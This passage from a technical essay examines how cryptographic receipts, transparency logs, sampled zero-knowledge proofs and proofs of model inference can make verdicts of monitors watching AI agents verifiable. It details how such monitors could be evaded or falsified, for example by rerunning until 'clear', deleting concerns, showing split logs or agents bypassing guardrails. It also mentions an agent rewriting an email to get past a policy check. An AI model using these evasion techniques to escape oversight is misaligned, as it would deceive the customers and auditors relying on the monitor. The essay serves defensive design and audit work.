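The proposal lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. If such a proof is impossible, the protocol needs a new design. The developers of the software that moves data between GPUs also do not guarantee a stable format, so the auditor cannot yet match the bytes on the cable to the model's numbers. Traffic between GPUs in the same server never reaches the tap. The design does not cover reinforcement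 learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, although both are increasingly important for the most capable systems. I would treat the 36 months as a target rather than a forecast.

A tap would be less useful for monitoring an agent. It could record how much data the agent's server sent to an email provider and when, but not the contents, which TLS encrypts. The operator also cannot reproduce the traffic by rerunning the agent, because outside services will respond differently. The operator would instead have to decrypt the recorded traffic with the session key, which is close to what the proxy design for web sessions already does.

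### Comparing the methods

The methods provide different properties out of the four from the previous section (fixed, authentic, accurate and complete):

| Method | What the input gains | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Authentic: the gateway or model provider signed them | The signer |
| ZCAM | Authentic: an app on an Apple device signed the photo | Apple, the app's developer and the phone's owner |
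| Web session with a notary | Authentic: the website sent this response | The website and the notary |
| Gateway in a TEE | Authentic: a known program signed the messages | The hardware maker, the data center and whoever reviewed the program |
| Agentic Witnessing | Fixed: the files cannot change during the audit | The same parties as for a TEE, and the provider of the auditor's model |
| Auditor's network tap | Authentic, with some evidence of accuracy: this traffic crossed the cable | Whoever installed and controls the tap |

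An operator can combine methods, but the added protection depends on whether the methods share a weakness. If the customer requires both a gateway's signature and a web-session proof from the email provider for the same email, the operator has to deceive or corrupt two separate parties to fake that email. If the gateway and the notary both run in TEEs from the same manufacturer, one hardware flaw could defeat both.

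## Missing records, sampled proofs and reused verdicts

Each receipt covers only one run of the guest program, even if every input to that run was signed and accurate. A customer usually wants to know about a longer period, such as whether the agent leaked anything in September.

Suppose the operator sends her 30 valid receipts, each with "clear" in the journal. They could all come from the same quiet Sunday. A summary program that combines daily receipts has the same weakness. Unless its programmer made it compare the dates, the operator can give it one receipt 30 times. To conclude that the monitor found nothing in September, the customer needs to know that:

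- every action reached the log
- nobody changed the log afterwards, and everyone sees the same log
- the monitor read every entry, and the operator did not pick among several verdicts
- each receipt belongs to the day it is supposed to cover

### Deleted entries and entries that never existed

Take the three actions of the running example as log entries: e₁ (looking up the file), e₂ (sending part of it to an outside service) and e₃ (the email). A hash chain links them like this:

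g₁ = H(e₁)  g₂ = H(g₁, e₂)  g₃ = H(g₂, e₃)

If the operator deletes e₂, the last hash becomes H(g₁, e₃), which differs from g₃. Swapping two entries also changes the last hash. Akmon's *Trust and threat model*, which documents a tool that records AI agents' sessions, calls the last hash the head and notes that this one value pins the whole record.

However, the operator can recompute the chain after any change, so a customer can detect the change only if someone outside the company already has g₃. The end of the chain is the easiest part to remove, since g₂ is a valid head for a log that stops before the email.

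Signing the head does not solve this. According to Akmon, anyone who controls the file can remove the signature, and the rest of the record still passes the integrity check. Cryptography cannot prove that something is missing, so the verifier must require a signature. Likewise, a customer notices a missing receipt only if she knows to expect one.

To check a chain, an auditor has to rehash every entry. A Merkle tree allows a shortcut called a consistency proof, which shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries. Suppose the log had three entries last night and has four this morning. If h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the entries and h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), the two roots are

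last night: H(h₁₂, h₃)  this morning: H(h₁₂, H(h₃, h₄))

The operator sends the auditor h₁₂, h₃ and h₄, and the auditor computes both roots from them. If the operator had deleted the email overnight, it could not find three hashes that give both published roots. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the general method, which needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries, or 672 bytes with SHA-256.

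Neither structure can reveal an email that never reached the log, because a log with only e₁ and e₂ passes every consistency check.

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the text and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent worked around the policy. They suggest that markers for the start and end of each phase may help distinguish a phase that did not happen from one that nobody recorded, but they treat the problem as open. An operator who controls the logging software can leave out both markers.

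A gateway run by another company can help reveal missing records by signing a running number with every message. A log with messages 1, 2 and 4 then has a visible gap. The operator could still drop the last messages of the day, so the gateway should also sign the day's message count. The guest program can check the numbers and the count, but only for messages that pass through the gateway.

### Showing different people different logs

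An operator can keep two logs, one with the email and one without, and give the auditor the root of the full log and the customer the root of the other. This is called a split view. Both logs grow without deletions, so both pass every consistency check. The auditor and the customer discover this only if they compare roots.

The operator could prevent suspicion by publishing each root where everybody can see it. Certificate Transparency, the system that Laurie and colleagues specify, is a large-scale model for this. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. An authority that cheats or makes a mistake can sign a certificate that lets a criminal impersonate a bank. Public logs help to expose such certificates:

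1. The authority submits the certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
2. Browsers refuse certificates that come without signed timestamps.
3. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never asked for.

Authorities have to use the logs because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Kong, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTng* that a dishonest authority could otherwise choose not to publish a certificate. An AI agent's email, however, reaches its recipient whether or not anyone logged it. To copy Certificate Transparency, a monitor would need something that blocks unlogged actions, such as a gateway that forwards a message only after an outside log has signed for it.

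A bank also knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognize a false one. The monitor's customer does not know what the agent did and sees only a root, so publishing the root does not help her notice a missing email.

Certificate Transparency also has a problem with split views. Laurie and colleagues concede that clients have to trust each log's operator not to show different versions of the log to different people. Comparing signed roots would expose this, but the specification doesn't define how to compare them, and Kong and colleagues report that nobody has deployed a method. Browsers typically require timestamps from two logs instead, but the certificate authority, which may be dishonest, chooses which two. In CTng, a group of organizations that watch the logs jointly signs one version of each log. The basic prototype supports 32 of these organizations and tolerates up to 8 dishonest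 ones.

A monitor's operator could use witnesses, which are servers run by outsiders to sign a log's roots. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness stores the last version it signed for each log. It signs a new root only if the log's operator supplies a valid consistency proof from that version, and it refuses to sign a different root for a log of the same size. An honest witness therefore cannot sign two conflicting versions of the operator's log.

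Suppose there are five witnesses and customers require signatures from three. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the operator needs a dishonest witness to get both roots signed. If customers require four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses.

The customer's software also has to count separate logs correctly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), versions of the signature-checking library sigstore-go before 1.2.0 did not, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several.

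Witnesses do not check whether log entries are true or harmless. *Transparency Logs* (transparency.dev) warns that people often forget some of the checks because they believe the log is already verified. *The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) proposes using witnesses for AI agents' event logs, but it is an independent draft, not an internet standard.

### Running the monitor until it returns "clear"

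Even when the log is complete and undisputed, the operator can run the monitor several times and keep the verdict it prefers, because the model's scores vary between runs. Suppose a record gets the verdict "violation" in 90% of runs. The chance of at least one "clear" in n runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for 10 runs and 90% for 22. The operator can then make a receipt for a "clear" run and never tell the customer about the others.

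The operator can also choose where to cut the record. In the running example, if one run ends after the second action and another starts with the third, the totals are 5 and 4, and both verdicts are "clear".

A fixed schedule, such as one run for each calendar day, takes this choice away from the operator. (The agent could still perform two actions before midnight and the third after it, so overlapping periods are safer.) The operator should also publish the root of the day's log before the model reads it, and the guest program should write that root to the journal, along with the numbers of the entries it covered:

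| Day | Entries | Log root | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | 1–340 | R₁ | "clear" |
| 6 September | 341–702 | R₂ | "clear" |
| 7 September | 710–1,015 | R₃ | "clear" |

The customer can see that no verdict covers entries 703 to 709. The entry numbers also show how busy the agent was, but a summary program could check them privately and report only whether there are gaps.

None of this stops the operator from running the model repeatedly on the same record. To prevent that, an outsider has to register a number for each run before the model produces any scores, and only the first run for each day should count. If another company signs the model's scores, it should include the run's number in what it signs and sign only one answer per number. Otherwise the operator could rerun the model privately until the scores are low and register that run afterwards. An operator that runs the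 model itself could privately try different random seeds, so the seed should come from outside, after the operator has committed to the record.

If receipts are due on a fixed schedule, a missing one is a warning sign. The operator may be hiding a violation, or the zkVM may have failed, so the contract needs a rule for missing receipts, such as letting an auditor read that day's record.

### Proving only a random sample

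An operator that finds it too expensive to prove every verdict can prove a random sample, as Mnemom does. If each verdict has probability p of being in the sample, the chance that k falsified verdicts all escape is

(1 − p)ᵏ

| Falsified verdicts | All escape a 10% sample | All escape a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 22 | 9.8% | 80% |
| 44 | 0.97% | 64% |
| 230 | 3 in 100 billion | 9.9% |

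With a 10% sample, an operator that falsifies a single verdict has a 90% chance of avoiding detection, whether it issues a hundred verdicts a year or a million. Sampling therefore works well against an operator that cheats routinely, but poorly against one that wants to hide a single serious leak.

Kong and colleagues note that Google's Chrome browser checks certificate logs by auditing a small proportion of signed timestamps, which can reveal a log operator that promised to add a certificate and never did.

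The figures in the table assume that the operator cannot predict the draw. If it knows which verdicts it will have to prove, it can handle those honestly and falsify the rest. The operator should therefore publish a root that commits it to all the day's verdicts and their inputs before it receives a random number r from outside, perhaps from the customer. Verdict i needs a proof if H(r, i) is divisible by 10.

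The operator must not be able to influence the draw either. If the published root were used in place of r, the operator could keep retrying in private, as with Fiat–Shamir, until the draw missed every falsified verdict. This would take about 103 attempts on average with 44 falsified verdicts, and about 1.4 billion with 200, which is still feasible on a fast graphics card. An operator could also influence the result by failing to deliver an inconvenient proof, so customers should not simply excuse missing proofs.

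The falsification must also lie in a step that the proof covers. If checking a falsified verdict exposes it with probability d, the chance that all k escape is

(1 − pd)ᵏ

If the operator raised the threshold, d is practically 1, because the program with the right image ID would not have given that verdict. If the operator changed the email's score from 4 to 0 before the guest program started, and the proof covers only the verdict rule, d is 0, so all the falsified verdicts go undetected even if the operator proves every one of them.

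### Using an old verdict again

A genuine "clear" from last week still passes verification today, so an operator could present it again for a different day or a different agent. This is called a replay. Ethereum's draft standard for policy verdicts, in which a contract carries out an agent's action only after checking a proof, has several fields that prevent replays:

| Field | What it prevents |
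|---|---|
| Agent ID | One agent uses another's verdict |
| Action commitment | The agent uses the verdict for a different action |
| Action nonce | One verdict covers two identical actions |
| Executor | Somebody else copies the verdict and uses it first |
| Expiry | The agent uses an old permission |
| Nullifier | The agent uses the same verdict twice |

The action commitment is a hash that covers the blockchain, the company's policy domain, the agent, the target address, the amount, the instructions and the nonce. Here the nonce is a counter that goes up with each of the agent's actions. Without the nonce, two payments of $100 to the same supplier would have the same commitment.

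The nullifier is a single-use identifier:

nullifier = H(policy domain, agent ID, action commitment, nonce)

The contract stores the nullifier when it accepts a verdict and rejects any later verdict with the same nullifier. The proven program must compute the nullifier itself, because if the company could supply it as an input, it could make several valid verdicts for one action, each with a different nullifier. If any check fails, the contract must cancel the whole transaction.

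If a verdict has a long expiry time, an agent can keep working when the company's policy system goes down for a while, but it can also keep using a permission that the company has since withdrawn. According to the draft, no expiry time prevents both interruptions and the use of withdrawn permissions.

Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) acknowledge in *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts* that their reference implementation is unaudited. It proves only that an action is on an approved list and does not yet use the general interpreter that the standard calls for.

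A monitor's verdict is about past actions, so some of these fields would need to change. The journal should name the agent and the period, and the customer should accept only one verdict for each agent and period. An expiry time makes less sense, because a correct "clear" for 5 September is still correct in October. The customer needs a deadline for receiving the verdict instead.

A receipt alone doesn't show when the operator made it. As with a TEE's attestation report, the customer can send a random number and check that it appears in the journal, which shows that the operator made the receipt after she sent the number. If a witness later signs a timestamped root of a log that contains the receipt, the operator must have made the receipt before the witness signed. But a new receipt can be about an old record, so the customer also has to compare the log root in the journal with the one the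 operator published for 5 September.

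## Proving the verdict rule and proving the model that reads the record

A customer may have a receipt for every day in September, each tied to the right log, and still not know how much of the monitor the receipts cover. In the running example, a model M reads the record x and produces the observations o, and the verdict rule V turns them into the verdict v. A proof of the rule alone states:

there exists o such that V(o) = v

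A proof that also covers the model, with weights W, states:

there exist W, x and o such that M(W, x) = o and V(o) = v

Here W and x must also match commitments that the verifier already holds. Mnemom, a company that monitors AI agents, offers proofs of the verdict rule alone. Proofs of the model take far more computation, and they have only recently been reported for models large enough to read an agent's log.

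### Mnemom's monitor

Mnemom's customers send their agents' requests through its gateway, a server between the agent and the company that hosts the agent's model. Garden, in *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describes roughly these steps:

1. The customer writes an Alignment Card, a file listing what the agent may do, what it must not do and when it should ask a human. A support agent's card might allow it to read tickets and draft replies but forbid it to issue refunds.
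2. The gateway copies the reply from the agent's model, including the reasoning, and passes the original on without delay.
3. A second model compares the reasoning with the card. It lists its concerns, each with a category, a severity and a description, and suggests a verdict.
4. A deterministic rule derives the verdict from the concerns. The possible verdicts are "clear", "review needed" and "boundary violation".
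5. Mnemom signs the result and adds it to a hash chain and a Merkle tree. For some verdicts, it also makes a zkVM proof.

The rule applies thresholds, category weights and severity levels. The proven program computes the verdict from the concerns the model reports and ignores the verdict the model suggests, so it would expose a model that reports a severe concern and then concludes "clear". According to Garden, the program runs in about 10,000 processor cycles and takes less than a second to prove, which is plausible for so short a program.

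The second model reads the agent's reasoning, not its actions. Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* (2026) acknowledges that the protocol cannot analyze models that do not show their reasoning. If the software doesn't recognize the format of a reply, it uses text patterns to search for reasoning and assigns the result a confidence of 0.3, compared with 0.9 or 1 for the three providers it supports directly.

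Garden's posts name two zkVMs. The original announcement describes RISC Zero proofs that customers can check in a browser, while posts from March 2026 mention SP1. Mnemom may have switched or may use both. An auditor needs to know which, because the two have different verifiers and security advisories. SP1's STARK proofs also do not hide the private input unless the operator converts them to another format. Nobody outside Mnemom appears to have published a test of the system.

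### Which verdicts get a proof

Mnemom generates a proof for every verdict of a boundary violation and for a random 10% of its other verdicts. A customer whose agent Mnemom has blocked can therefore check that the verdict rule turns the reported concerns into a violation.

It is less useful to somebody who fears a false "clear". An operator who changes "violation" to "clear" also moves the verdict out of the group that always gets a proof, and a single falsified verdict then has a 90% chance of not being sampled. Garden points out that the draw happens after the analysis, so the analysis software has no information about which verdicts will need a proof. But Mnemom runs both the analysis and the draw, and Garden mentions no outside source of random numbers.

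Sampling also saves little at the price Garden gives, about $0.005 per proof. If an agent receives 10,000 verdicts a month, proving all of them would cost $50, and proving a 10% sample would cost $5. A customer worried about one serious leak would probably prefer to have every verdict proved.

### The rule's parameters and the input hashes

Garden lists three private inputs to the guest program: the observations, the hashes of what the model read, and the parameters of the rule. The customer sees them only if the program writes them to the journal, and Garden does not specify what the journal contains. An auditor would have to answer two questions from the guest program's source code:

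| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the journal identify the parameters? | The customer can compare them with the ones in her contract | Mnemom could use thresholds that no concern can reach |
| Does the program compute the hashes itself? | The hashes belong to texts that the host supplied | The host can attach the hashes of any texts it likes |

The program probably does not check that the hash of the agent's reasoning matches the reasoning itself. Garden's list includes the hash but not the text, and a program cannot recompute the hash of a text it does not have. If the list is complete, Mnemom could pair the hash of yesterday's reasoning with an empty list of concerns and prove a verdict of "clear".

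If the program received the full text, the proof would show that the host had both a list of concerns and a text with this hash. It would not show that the concerns came from the text, because the model that produced them ran outside the zkVM. A signature from the model's provider could attest to that link.

As Garden describes it, the certificate that accompanies each verdict has hashes of the reasoning, the card, the declared values and the context, but not of the observations. Adding a hash of the observations to the journal would at least prevent Mnemom from later showing an auditor a different list. The certificate also contains the categories of the concerns and a summary of the reasoning, so it reveals more about the record than the proof does.

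### Can the auditor still lie?

Garden describes the result in one sentence: "We prove the auditor's judgment was honest." The claim holds for only one of these five ways to cheat:

| What a dishonest auditor does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reports "clear" when the concerns lead to "violation" | No valid proof is possible, but the customer notices only if this verdict needs one |
| Deletes a severe concern before the rule runs | Valid proof of "clear" |
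| Tells the model to overlook refunds | Valid proof of "clear" |
| Uses a weaker model than the certificate names | Valid proof of whatever verdict follows |
| Gives the model another agent's reasoning | Valid proof of whatever verdict follows |

Garden's list of limits is more cautious than the slogan. Garden acknowledges that the model can miss a violation, misjudge its severity or report a problem that does not exist, and that customers depend on Mnemom to publish the right Merkle root. But it describes the proof as covering whatever the model found, which assumes that nobody changed the model's findings before they reached the guest program.

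Mnemom also tests how often attackers can fool the monitor. Garden (2026), *Building a Live Adversarial Arena for AI Safety Testing*, describes 15 AI agents that attack it around the clock. After more than 3,200 attempts, the monitor had detected 91.8%. It detected 100% of attempts to get around the agent's policy but only 71.9% of attacks that manipulate timestamps and other session data. The plain average over the six kinds of attack is 86.4%, so the agents must have tried the easily detected kinds more often. The monitor missed about 260 attacks in total, and Mnemom could have made a valid proof of its verdict on each of them.

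### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

A language model is a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by large tables of weights and applies functions that are not simple sums or products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a model with 7 billion parameters performs about 10¹³ multiplications and additions to read 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

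In an ordinary zkVM, 10¹³ operations would take at least 10¹³ processor cycles, a billion times as many as Mnemom's rule takes. An M1 MacBook working at the speed in RISC Zero's 2023 datasheet would need more than 13 years to prove them. Most proof systems for large models therefore use a method called sumcheck, which works well for matrix products because each entry is a long sum.

Take one output of a layer with weights 3 and 1 and inputs 2 and 5. The output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. With arithmetic modulo 17, as in the earlier STARK example, the prover turns the weights and the inputs into two lines:

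a(x) = 3 − 2x  b(x) = 2 + 3x

At x = 0 they give the first weight and the first input, and at x = 1 the second ones. The prover sends their product:

p(x) = a(x) × b(x) = 6 + 5x − 6x²

The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 5 = 11. She then picks a random point, say 4, and compares p(4), which is 15, with a(4) × b(4) = 12 × 14, which also leaves a remainder of 15. If the prover had claimed an output of 10, it would have needed a different polynomial, such as 6 + 4x − 6x². The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 10, but its value at 4 is 11 instead of 15, so the test fails.

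A sum of a million terms takes 20 such rounds, and each round halves the number of terms. At the end, the verifier needs one value from the weights and one from the layer's inputs. The first comes from the commitment to the weights. The second leads to another sumcheck for the layer before, so the proof works backward from the model's output to the record. (The polynomial p would reveal something about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask it.)

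The verifier now has little to do, but the prover must still compute everything. GPUs are fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas proofs use field elements of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to keep track of every intermediate value. When Xia and colleagues proved a run of a model with only 270 million parameters on 1,024 tokens, the software used 260 GB of system memory besides the GPU's own memory.

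Functions such as exponentials and square roots are awkward to write as polynomial equations, so provers usually list every allowed input-output pair in a table and prove that each pair they used appears in it. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows. In one system for fine-tuning models, these lookups took 27–39% of the proving time.

### The fixed-point mismatch

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, in which the number of digits after the point can vary. Provers usually convert the numbers to fixed-point form by rounding them to multiples of a fixed step, so that they can be treated as integers. The converted model differs slightly from the original, and that difference can change a verdict.

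Suppose the monitor's model gives each possible severity a number of points and picks the severity with the most. For the email in the running example, it adds two weights for each option, and the converted model rounds every weight to the nearest eighth:

| Severity | Original weights | Original points | Rounded weights | Rounded points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 + 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.25 + 0.125 | 0.375 |
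| 2 | 0.19 + 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 |

The original model scores the email 4, so the three actions total 9 and the verdict is "violation". The rounded model scores it 2, so the total is 7 and the verdict is "clear", even though both models worked correctly. Real systems use much finer steps, and Xia and colleagues cite evidence that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. But when two options have almost the same number of points, a small rounding error can change which one is chosen.

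If an operator uses the original model in production but proves the execution of the rounded one, the proof is about a model that did not produce the verdict. Using the rounded model for both solves this, but the operator then has to repeat any accuracy tests, because the earlier tests used a different model. The rounded model's integer arithmetic also has the advantage of giving exactly the same result on every machine, unlike floating-point arithmetic.

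### Reported results since 2024

Xia and colleagues collected most of the figures below. The NANOZK figures come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which also examines the claims of Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026.

| Year | System | Model | Reported speed | What was rounded or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens, on one GPU | Fixed-point numbers; no generated text |
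| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per pass, on a CPU server | Partial implementation for a single token |
| 2026 | NANOZK | One block (a group of layers) of a small model | 68 seconds for a block as wide as GPT-2's, projected | No complete model; full blocks measured only up to a sixth of that width |
| 2026 | DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million) and Gemma 3 (270 million) | 174 and 86 tokens per minute, on CPU servers | Integers instead of floating-point numbers |
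| 2026 | Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 53 tokens per second, on one GPU | Matrix products in 8-bit integers; at most 16,000 tokens |

The table shows a change in what the systems prove. It does not rank them, because they ran on different hardware with inputs of different lengths. zkLLM covers one pass through a model, but a monitor that generates written observations needs a pass for every new token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished answer as a whole instead of repeating the generation step by step inside the proof. The paper describes zkLLM as covering only parts of the process and DeepProve as the first system to cover all of it.

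Outside tests of these systems have produced less favorable results. Xia and colleagues estimate from measurements on one layer that the public zkLLM code would take about 25.5 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters, nearly twice the published time for a model with 13 billion. More seriously, in the version they tested, a proof still passed after someone changed the model's weights. A proof from that code would not show a monitor's customer which model had read the record. They call this a limitation of the code, so it may not affect zkLLM's design.

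DeepProve reached 57 tokens per minute when tested in a setting where its developers had reported 64. The 57 figure apparently leaves out the time spent running the converted model and recording its intermediate values, which was two thirds of the total. The whole job took 1,615 seconds for 512 tokens, or about 19 tokens per minute.

Attestable's reported rate is about 18 times DeepProve's rate for GPT-2, on a model 250 times as large, which would be a huge advance. Some of the difference must come from hardware, since Attestable used a fast GPU. But noze notes that the company has not named its proof system or published its proving times, memory use or security analysis, and that nobody else can rerun the tests. Attestable calls its results alpha. I would not plan an audit around these figures until somebody outside the company has reproduced them.

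Proving the model is still much more expensive than proving the rule, but probably by a smaller factor than Garden's older estimates suggest. Garden puts a full inference proof at $1,000 to more than $10,000 and calls the rule's proof at least six orders of magnitude cheaper. If the rule's proof costs $0.005, an inference proof would have to cost at least $5,000 for this to be true, so the claim holds only for the upper part of the range. In 2024, zkLLM reported a proof that took 13 minutes on one GPU. Renting the GPU for that long would cost far less than $1,000, although the proof covers only a single pass through a medium-sized model.

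### What a proof of the model adds

A proof of the model shows that these weights produced these observations from this input. The operator could no longer change the email's score from 4 to 0 between the model and the rule. If the model always picks its most likely answer, the operator also gains nothing by rerunning it, because the same weights and prompt give the same scores.

Garden argues that such a proof would add little, because it shows only that the model produced the output, not that the output is correct. That limit is real, but it also applies to Mnemom's own proof of the rule. Proving the model's output would still prevent one kind of cheating in the table above, deleting a concern. It would also prevent the use of a weaker model or another agent's reasoning, if the customer has the right commitments to the weights and the record.

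The commitment has to cover the whole prompt, including the operator's instructions. Otherwise the operator could still tell the model to overlook refunds. If the instructions are secret, an auditor has to read them, just as with a secret verdict rule.

The customer also needs to know something about the weights. Xia and colleagues describe a trick in which a provider keeps a model's structure and number of parameters but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller model, and the proof is still valid. A monitor's operator could go further and train a model that always returns low scores. Committing to the weights of a well-known public model avoids this, since anyone can download the model and compute the same commitment. If the model is private, an auditor would have to test the committed weights.

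The prover also needs the model's weights, and many monitors use a model that belongs to another company. The usage example in Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* package calls Claude Haiku through Anthropic's servers. Mnemom does not have that model's weights, so it could not prove the model's run, however little compute the proof took. Anthropic would have to make the proof, or Mnemom would have to use a model whose weights are public.

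Even a complete proof would not show that the observations are right, because if the model misreads the email and scores it 2, the proof that it output 2 is still valid.

### Small monitors and proofs on demand

An operator could use a monitor small enough to prove in full. In Xia and colleagues' tests, proving that a 270-million-parameter model had read 1,024 tokens took about 21 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, an operator with 100 records of this length per day would need two such GPUs. Many companies could afford that, but a day's log for a busy agent can be far longer than 1,024 tokens, and a model this small will probably miss leaks that a larger one would detect.

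The operator could run both the small model and the large one on every record and prove only the small one's verdict. If the small monitor returns "violation" and the large one "clear", the customer can ask an auditor to look at that record. The operator would then be unable to hide anything the small monitor detects, but the customer would still have to trust the operator to report leaks that only the large one can detect.

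Alternatively, the operator could prove the large model's run only when somebody disputes a verdict. Xia and colleagues list a version of this, committing first and proving later, among the field's open problems. The operator would keep the data and publish commitments to the weights, the prompt and the observations with each verdict. Waiting half an hour for a proof is no problem when the dispute is about one serious leak. But the production model must use the same integer arithmetic as the proof, or the operator may be unable to prove an honest verdict.

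Running the model in a TEE, as Jin and colleagues do for their guardrail, would avoid the proving time and the conversion to integers. The operator could still use a zkVM for the rule.

Some of the judgment may not need a model. In the running example, the agent emailed part of a customer's file to the wrong person. If a gateway signs each message, a guest program can check every recipient against the company's list of approved addresses and return "violation" if any is not on it. This is ordinary code, so the zkVM can prove everything from the signed log to the verdict, and there are no scores for the operator to change. But the program would not detect confidential details in an email to an approved address, so the operator would still need a model to check the text.

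## Correctly computed verdicts that are wrong

Suppose the operator closes every gap, so that an outside gateway signs each message, witnesses sign the log, and a proof covers both the monitor's model and the verdict rule. The model can still score the leaked email 2 instead of 4, and the customer receives a valid receipt for a wrong "clear" verdict even though nobody cheated. Finding out how often this happens requires testing the monitor on cases where the right answer is known.

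### Rare harm and false alarms

Take a monitor that reads 100,000 sessions, each of them one run of the agent from start to finish. In 100 sessions, the agent did something harmful. The monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | "violation" | "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful sessions | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless sessions | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. All 100,000 verdicts can carry valid receipts, including the 1,009 wrong ones.

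So few alarms are right because harm is rare. The same monitor does much better where harm is common:

| Harmful sessions in 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

A customer who gets a receipt for "violation" therefore can't conclude that the agent probably did something harmful. Somebody has to read the session.

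A "clear" is wrong far less often than an alarm, only about 1 time in 9,900, largely because 999 of every 1,000 sessions are harmless. A program that always returned "clear" without reading anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for this monitor. Recall and precision are therefore more useful than overall accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches (here 90%), and precision is the share of its alarms that are right (here 8%).

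The ten missed sessions are also hard to find afterwards. An auditor who rereads 1,000 randomly chosen "clear" sessions has about a 10% chance of finding at least one.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues' system for exposing skipped guardrails has the same limit. A public wrapper program that includes the guardrail starts inside a TEE, and the hardware hashes it before the developer loads the private agent. The wrapper passes the agent's messages and tool calls through the guardrail. For each reply, the TEE signs an attestation containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user checks both hashes.

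The system was tested on an Amazon server with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, under three kinds of tampering. The check detected a changed line in the guardrail's code in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the attestation in all 100, and a changed reply in all 100. Working hashes and signatures should always give this result, so the tests confirm that the software is put together correctly, but they don't measure how well the guardrail judges.

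The TEE made replies and guardrail checks 25–38% slower. The paper gives an average of 34%, but that matches only one of its two datasets, and the average over all four measurements is 30%. Creating an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times as much as a small server that could run the agent without a TEE, mainly because everything the guardrail needs has to fit into memory.

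Jin and colleagues also measured how often the two guardrails in their tests were right:

| Guardrail | What it looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Loki | False claims | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe examples and flagged 11% of the safe ones. Its precision looks tolerable only because about 23% of the test examples were unsafe, a share calculated from the published figures. If it had the same error rates on 100,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, it would raise 54 true alarms and about 11,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 200 would be right.

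A valid attestation also leaves some doubt about whether Llama Guard ran. The TEE sent all model calls, including those to Llama Guard, to outside services, so the user has to trust those services to have run the right model. The hashed program also doesn't include the agent. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting developers to loading prompts, which cannot execute anything.

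The proof-of-guardrail paper warns against interpreting or advertising such a proof as proof of safety. Users can check the guardrail's hash only if its code is public, but a developer can then search for what the guardrail misses. In the paper's example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof along with false advice that got past the guardrail. The paper recommends that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice. This requires someone to have tested the guardrails, which publishing them makes possible.

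Another response is to rely less on models. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that training can make an agent less likely to take unsafe actions but can never rule them out, and it favors fixed, "symbolic" rules. The check of email recipients in the previous section is such a rule.

### Proving a test result

If a monitor's error rate is measurable, the operator can also prove the measurement. A certified error rate needs both a reliable evaluation and a verifiable audit, which Reuel and colleagues list separately in their taxonomy of open problems.

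*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company can prove the benchmark score of a private model. The company publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a test set and makes a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proofs and count the right answers. If the company wants to keep the answers private, it can make a further proof that reveals only the total score.

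However, overall accuracy can be misleading. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals that it works much better on white and male faces. A monitor's overall accuracy can be even more misleading, because the program that always returns "clear" would be certified as 99.9% accurate. A monitor's certificate therefore has to give its recall and false-alarm rate separately.

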